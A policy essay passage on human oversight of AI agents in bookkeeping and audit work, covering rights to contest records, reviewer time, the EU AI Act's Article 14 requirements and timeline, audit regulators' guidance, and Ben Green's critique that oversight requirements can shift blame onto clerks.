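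### The authority to object

Reviewers who find an error also need a way to act on it, and one simple measure is a right to contest the record. A clerk, supplier or employee should be able to mark a figure as disputed, and this should stop any payment, debt or penalty based on it until someone answers with evidence. Sub-postmasters had no such option in Horizon. EU data protection law lets people contest some fully automated decisions about them, but it does not give companies this right, so a small supplier that is a company needs it in its contract.

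Some people will dispute figures they know are correct, and answering them takes work. A time limit for both sides would help. If most disputes are unfounded, that is also useful evidence about the system.

People can't contest a record effectively if the other side hides the faults it knows about. A contract can require the software supplier to share its list of known faults and to tell customers when it changes the model. Lawyers have proposed a similar disclosure rule for courts, which now presume that computers work properly. Suppliers may resist because such a list would help attackers and competitors, so some faults might have to stay confidential until the supplier fixes them.

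Protected time for checking may be the easiest measure to promise and the easiest to take away. In the example above, the team needs 20 hours a day, and managers are most likely to want those hours for something else at month-end. A company can protect the time by tying the agent's output to the hours reviewers have available. If they have only ten hours one day, the agent is allowed to complete only 500 transactions and the rest wait. A manager who cuts the checking then also slows the work, and has to justify the decision to somebody. There is little direct evidence for any of these measures, except from cases where people lacked them.

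### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU has put some of these ideas into law. Article 14 of its AI Act covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

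- understand what the system can and cannot do, and detect unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- stop it safely

Other articles fill some of the gaps. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and Article 26 requires organisations that use them to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act therefore formally covers the record, the knowledge and the authority, but Article 14 sets no standard for how many errors overseers should catch. A company could try to satisfy the clause on automation bias with a training slide, but a regulator would learn much more from how many planted errors its overseers caught over a month.

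The Act covers only a small part of clerical and managerial work. *Recital 57* covers AI that helps choose job applicants, decides on promotion or dismissal, monitors or evaluates workers, or allocates tasks based on their behaviour or personal traits. An agent that assigns invoices by comparing Anna's and Ben's productivity would probably count, while one that gives the next invoice to whoever is free probably wouldn't. The Act also covers AI that judges people's creditworthiness or their eligibility for essential public benefits.

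The EU AI Act's high-risk category doesn't include ordinary bookkeeping, supplier payments or bank reconciliation. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) say that a system assessing only companies' creditworthiness is also outside it. Article 14's human oversight requirements would therefore not have applied to most of the failures in earlier sections, even if an AI agent had caused them.

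Under the draft, a company can't change a system's classification by adding a human approver. Linked agents that together serve a high-risk purpose count as one system, so a company can't avoid the rules by having one agent collect performance data and another recommend who should be dismissed. Systems that only do narrow procedural tasks, such as sorting documents or finding duplicates, can be exempt unless they build profiles of people or feed into a larger high-risk system.

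These rules don't apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments adopted in July moved the date for the uses above to 2 December 2027, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2028 as the date for high-risk AI built into regulated products. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives late technical standards as one reason for the changes. It also weakens a separate duty on organisations, which previously had to ensure their staff's understanding of AI and now have to support it.

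### What audit regulators say about AI

Ordinary bookkeeping is still subject to accounting law and auditing standards, and regulators have mostly applied these to AI without writing separate rules. In a July 2024 report on generative AI, the PCAOB's staff stressed that auditors remain responsible for their work and must supervise it whatever tools they use. Amendments to the auditing standards made that year require auditors who use software to pick out unusual items to also investigate what those items mean. They apply to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, so for most companies they will first affect the audit of the 2026 accounts.

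In June 2025 Britain's Financial Reporting Council published guidance that works through an example of AI in an audit and explains what auditors should document. An accompanying review found that the six largest firms had procedures for approving automated tools but did not formally monitor how the tools affected audit quality. That is a significant gap, because a tool can pass every test before release and still leave auditors less likely to notice an error.

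Documentation creates a record but takes up auditors' time. A firm could test whether its auditors are retaining their knowledge by planting errors for them to find in training or internal inspections. Audit regulators are well placed to ask for the results.

### Does human oversight just shift the blame?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) argues that such policies can do harm. Green examined 41 policies that called for people to oversee government algorithms and found little evidence that people can do what the policies expect, such as recognising when an algorithm is wrong and overriding it in the right cases. Requiring oversight anyway lets an agency adopt a faulty algorithm with a false sense of security. When something goes wrong, the person overseeing the algorithm takes the blame, while the people who chose it can more easily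 avoid blame.

A clerk who clicks through hundreds of approval requests is in this position. If one clerk had five hours a day to approve all 1,000 transactions in the example above, they would have 18 seconds for each, and better logging would only make their position worse.

Green proposes that, before using an algorithm, an agency should have to show that its use is appropriate and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public should then be able to review the agency's case and reject it. A private company has no equivalent of a public vote, but its auditors or board could ask for the same evidence.

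I think Green is right about oversight that nobody has tested, but the argument is weaker for much of accounting. A lot of the research behind it is about predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, where the overseer has no correct answer to compare with, whereas an accountant usually does. Green's objection still applies almost in full to agents that judge employees or grant exceptions.

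A company can also make it harder to shift blame onto the clerk who approved a transaction. Next to each approval, the log could show how many transactions the clerk had to review that day, how much time they had, and which manager set the quota.
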